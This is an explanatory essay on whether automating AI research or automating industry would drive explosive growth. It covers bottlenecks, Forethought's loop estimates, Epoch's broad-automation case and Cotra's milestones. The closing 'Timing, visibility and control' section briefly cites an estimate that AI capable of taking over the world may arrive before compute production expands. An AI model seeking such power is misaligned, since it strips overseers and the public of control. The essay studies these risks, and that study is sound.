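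Suppose a factory has 100 people spread evenly over 20 equally important tasks, and machines take over 19 of the tasks with unlimited speed. If only the original five people do the last task, output rises 3.6-fold when *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, and doesn't rise at all when *σ* is zero. If the other 95 people also move to the last task, it gets 20 times the labor, and output rises 72-fold when *σ* is 0.3 and 20-fold when *σ* is zero.

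Binder's 20-fold figure is therefore cautious if workers can move freely. Jones and Tonetti's small gains apply to the period before workers move, which could last years if the last task left to people takes years to learn. A permanent bottleneck still stops the explosion after that, because once everybody is doing the last task, output can grow only as fast as the number of people and their productivity.

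Jones and Tonetti also simulate gradual automation, letting workers move between tasks. They calibrate one version to the US private sector, where they estimate that machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In that version, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without the acceleration.

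In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. So in this model, weak links delay an explosion until machines have taken over all of them.

The historical estimates behind these simulations are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks industries had automated and when, a step they call heroic. If automation happened half as fast as estimated, the lower bound on machines' advantage in the private sector drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The paper is marked as preliminary, so its numbers may change.

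In a critical blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites 13 percent growth in 2040 under Jones's fastest scenario but expects at least 30 percent, with automation arriving earlier than Jones allows for. The central weakness of using past automation as a guide is that even the fastest scenario extends the record of one industry, which doesn't show how quickly general-purpose robots would take over work once they exist.

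### How fast automation must continue

Davidson and colleagues found that automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it keeps advancing fast enough. The production function that Jones and Tonetti use shows roughly how fast that is.

Suppose *σ* is 0.3, workers move to whatever tasks remain, and machines are plentiful on all the others. Output then doubles each time the share of tasks left to people falls by 38 percent, say from 10 percent to 6.2 percent. If each doubling of AI and robot labor cuts the share by that much, output doubles too, and production has the same weight in the condition as if it were fully automated. If each doubling cuts the share by only 20 percent, output rises by 38 percent and the weight is about 0.46. The other loops would then have to supply more than half of what acceleration requires.

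The requirement is easier to meet if tasks are better substitutes for one another. A fall of 29 percent per doubling is enough when *σ* is 0.5, and a fall of 16 percent is enough when it is 0.75. In every case the share has to keep falling. Automating 95 percent of tasks and then stopping gives a large one-time gain but no lasting acceleration.

This is a lot of automation by historical standards. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share of private-sector tasks that people do fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, halving about every 40 years. If AI and robot labor grew 2.6-fold a year, as AI computing capacity has recently, that share would have to halve roughly every year for output to grow as fast.

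However, the chip-production loop doesn't need machines to do every job in the economy. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, including running a kindergarten, playing professional sports and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. None of these produces chips or electricity. If they remain human work, they may become very expensive and hold down measured GDP while the number of factories keeps doubling.

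Another of their examples, rewiring the electrical system of an old building, is closer to the work the loop requires. Installing a lithography machine, finding out why a new production line spoils its wafers and repairing a damaged power line are also skilled physical jobs that differ each time. The law may still require humans to decide whether to permit a power plant, even if a machine could do it. For chip and energy production, the weak-links argument is strongest for tasks like these.

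## Which loop would drive acceleration first

Installing lithography machines and repairing power lines may be among the last jobs AI learns to do. This matters less if AI progress can accelerate before then, and two accounts differ on whether it can. In the software-led account, AI companies automate their own research first, and the resulting AI systems work out how to automate industry. In the industry-led account, AI takes over ordinary jobs throughout the economy, and the resulting economic growth supplies the chips needed for further progress. Either course could end with both research and factories automated, but the accounts differ on what starts the acceleration.

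### How the emphasis shifted

Early work considered the whole economy. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. In his main argument, new ideas raise output, higher output pays for more AI systems, and these systems find more ideas. AI replaces people in both production and research, so the argument doesn't depend on which is automated first. Davidson found that many standard growth models predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers, and he concluded that such growth was plausible but far from certain. The economic experts in a survey he cites were much more skeptical, and all of them saw a 90 percent chance that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average.

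Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy focused on AI development itself. It estimated how long AI would take to go from performing 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to performing all of them. It measured progress in effective compute, so more chips and better algorithms both counted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. A new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to complete, so this forecast left little time for machine-built factories to contribute.

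Forethought's 2025 simulation held compute constant to find out how far software could go alone. The April 2025 slides *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) began with a quoted prediction that automating AI research would be "enough" to start intense feedback loops, even if robotics took longer. Davidson and colleagues' 2026 working paper combined these loops with the economic one.

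The software-led account therefore developed partly from the industry-led one. Davidson worked on all of these projects, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### Why software would probably come first

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, chip research next and chip production last. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, and their employers can record that work and use it to train AI. Chip researchers also do much of their work on computers, but their tasks are more varied and their experiments need physical equipment. Experienced chip engineers pass on much of their knowledge in person, and they work at companies that don't develop AI. Automating chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

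The loops also differ in how long each round takes. Training a leading model takes about three months, and improving a finished model can take much less. New chip technology takes many months to reach factories and then customers, and new factories take years. A company could train 16 generations of models, one after another, in the four years it takes to build a chip factory. Even if AI became able to do all the work in every loop on the same day, software would start accelerating long before the others. Companies that want rapid progress also have a reason to automate the quickest loop first.

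But the loops that would start later seem more likely to sustain acceleration. The table gives Forethought's estimates for the loops once AI has fully automated them.

| Automated loops | Chance that progress would accelerate |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

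These figures are judgments informed by estimates of the return to research, not results from a model. Forethought calls them very rough, and they leave out delays from regulation or conflict. If the strengths of the three loops were unrelated, there would be a 96.5 percent chance that at least one was strong enough to drive acceleration alone. The estimate for all three together is lower, at 90 percent, and Davidson and colleagues point out that the loops share weaknesses. For example, all three would be weaker if greater intelligence didn't help much with research. If the software loop proved weaker than expected, that would be a reason to expect less from the other two.

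*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) also concentrates on software. Twenty-two people wrote it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Davidson. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

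Their case for software rests on how quickly companies can use improved AI in research, and on how much research it already does. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent to 26 percent within half a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to do the work of 2 million to 200 million human researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's systems. The company in the running example has one million, which is below that range.

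Chan and colleagues conclude that software alone could drive an explosion and that governments should prepare for one, but they don't claim that it has begun. They consider the evidence on diminishing returns encouraging but limited, and the evidence on experimental compute mixed. Productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though newer systems are probably approaching it. Better chips and automated chip production could make an explosion more likely.

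In one of their calculations, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The calculation uses an average *λ* of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of discovery. That is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. If *λ* were 0.6 and the return to research stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. It would also require software to improve about a millionfold, instead of about 360-fold, and software might reach its limits before then.

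### The case for broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research will not lead. They estimate that R&D has accounted for only about 20 percent of the growth in US output per hour worked since 1988. Additional machines and buildings contributed about half, and much of the rest came from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. One percent more labor throughout the economy raises output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times the effect of 1 percent more research. They therefore expect a "general automation explosion", in which AI does more and more ordinary work and the economy reinvests the additional output.

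Erdil and Barnett's figures imply that the first AI workers would add about four times as much to output in research as in other jobs. The US spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so increasing research labor by 1 percent takes only a twentieth as many AI workers as increasing all labor by 1 percent, but has a fifth of the effect on output. If research gets less productive as these elasticities imply, the advantage would disappear once research labor had quadrupled. A very large AI workforce would therefore add more to output in other jobs.

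Erdil and Barnett reply that competitors and customers get most of the benefit of research, so companies have too little reason to invest in it. This argument applies less to AI research, because an AI company can keep a better algorithm secret and use it to run more AI researchers of its own.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that AI could do only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do by abstract reasoning alone, and only one of the five most important. The other eight require things like handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing a long study. An AI system able to do all 14 could do most other jobs too, so they expect companies to automate a large share of those jobs first.

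This argument is strong for biology but weaker for AI research, where the experiments run on computers. In 2026, AI was already writing most of the code at leading AI companies, while nine in ten executives in a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues said AI had not affected employment at their company. So far, then, automation has advanced further in AI research than in most other work. But AI hasn't taken over the whole job. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve in hours or days.

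Erdil and Barnett's best argument against a lasting software lead is that AI research also needs experiments, and more experiments eventually require more chips. If labor is a poor substitute for experiments, AI companies will soon gain more from automating the chip industry and its suppliers than from adding AI researchers. Broad automation could then contribute more to AI progress than automated AI research does, even if AI took over AI research first.

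### From research to production

A response to Erdil and Barnett, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, describes the usual expectation as an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion". The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in a 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, gives a way to say how far along this course we are. Cotra separates AI research from AI production, which covers chips, chipmaking machines, factories and power plants. Each has three milestones:

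- **Adequacy:** if all the people stopped working, AI could still keep the work going, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** the work would go faster without people.

Farm machinery hasn't even reached adequacy, because tractors would harvest nothing without people to operate them. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and expects it to get there within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy less than a year after that. AI systems at that stage could probably learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need. Automating production would then mainly require deploying AI widely enough and building enough robots.

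In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra says AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. That ability roughly corresponds to adequacy in production. The two forecasts leave about five years between AI systems that do research better without people and AI systems that can keep their own power plants running.

How the main source of acceleration might shift from software to industry depends on how quickly each is growing. In the earlier example, *r* is 0.7 and automation at first makes software progress eight times as fast.

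| Time since full automation | Software efficiency | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | Less than a month |
| 2¼ years | 3,000 times higher | 6 months |
| Almost 5 years | 50,000 times higher | 1 year |
| About 7 years | 200,000 times higher | 17 months |

In the first two and a quarter years, the company would go from running one million AI researchers to running about three billion on the same 100,000 chips. It could assign many of them to chips and robotics. Chips with better layouts, made with existing manufacturing processes, might reach data centers a year or two later. Better control software could improve existing robots almost immediately, and AI could guide inexperienced workers through installation jobs.

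Physical output would respond more slowly. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two years to double again. If companies started building robots on the first day, the second doubling would end in the sixth year, when software would take about 15 months to double. Industry could become the main source of growth soon afterward if its doubling time kept falling toward one year. If companies waited until the software burst was fading, this shift would come several years later.

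In this example, AI progress is fastest at the beginning and slows for years before industry can speed it up again. This resembles Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, in which software improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows, and the other loops start slowly but eventually become extremely fast. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI greatly shortens the delays in chip research and production, so these loops take over before progress noticeably slows.

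### How the handover could fail

A large workforce of AI researchers might lack the skills needed to improve chip production. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. Chan and colleagues think that AI research offers similar feedback, whereas biology and other fields may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive tests. Finding out why a production line spoils wafers is probably more like biology. Three billion AI researchers who are very good at speeding up code might therefore do little to improve a chip factory until they had worked in one for a long time.

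AI companies would also need access to chip factories. TSMC and ASML own many of the machines, records and test results that AI would have to learn from, and they have little reason to share these with an AI company that might later compete with them. They could demand a high price or use a rival AI company's models to develop their own AI. Governments could also restrict the sharing of chip technology.

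An AI company can improve its software without selling anything to the public, but investors won't fund trillions of dollars' worth of factories and power plants unless they expect enough customers for the additional AI. The company will probably have to show that its AI can do ordinary work for other businesses. At this point, the software-led account depends on the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett put first.

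Long delays might also persist. Forethought expects them to shrink because companies will automate the quicker parts of each loop first, and the resulting AI will find ways to speed up the slower ones. Shorter delays seem likely for paperwork, scheduling and engineering, but less certain for chipmaking machines, because suppliers have to make and test thousands of precise parts. If the delays stayed close to their current length, the pace at which people and early robots could build would limit AI progress after the software burst.

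### Timing, visibility and control

The accounts imply different experiences for the rest of the world. The middle column is Forethought's intermediate case, in which AI automates software and chip research but people still make the chips.

| | Software-led | Software and chip research | Industry-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely duration | Months to a few years | Longer, because factories must make each new chip | 5 to 20 years |
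| Early signs | Better AI models, perhaps only inside AI companies | Unusually large improvements in new chips | Job losses, new factories and power plants |
| Who shares control | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the US | Also chip companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Also many industrial companies, and countries such as China and the Gulf states |

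The range of 5 to 20 years comes from 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, which gives a few months for a loop in algorithms alone. The last row follows Forethought, which thinks a large enough software explosion could concentrate power in a single company. An industrial expansion would favor countries with strong industries and permissive rules, which might give some authoritarian governments an advantage.

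Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen explain why a need for more chips would make the change easier to see. If OpenAI had to sell its AI's labor to ASML to speed up chip production, the world would learn how useful the AI was, new factories would take time to build, and ASML and the Dutch government could influence what happened next. Greenblatt and Mallen nevertheless consider it about 60 percent likely that AI capable of taking over the world would arrive before developers had used AI to raise compute production more than tenfold above its trend. The estimate assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, and they say they could easily change it on reflection.

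AI could become dangerously powerful before industry changes much, even without an accelerating software loop. A one-time speed-up from automation could be enough, or AI companies could buy up production capacity that now makes chips for phones. This outcome may therefore be more likely than software sustaining acceleration on its own.

Erdil and Barnett expect several disruptive waves of job losses before AI makes the economy or technology grow explosively. By then, public opinion and policy would already have changed. In the software-led account, governments might have much less warning. AI companies published figures on automated research in 2026, but Chan and colleagues describe this voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven. They also note that companies use their newest systems internally first.

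Many countries could take part in an industrial expansion without controlling it. Dozens could build power plants and robots and still depend on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Until someone built a competing supplier, ASML could stall the chip-production loop everywhere.
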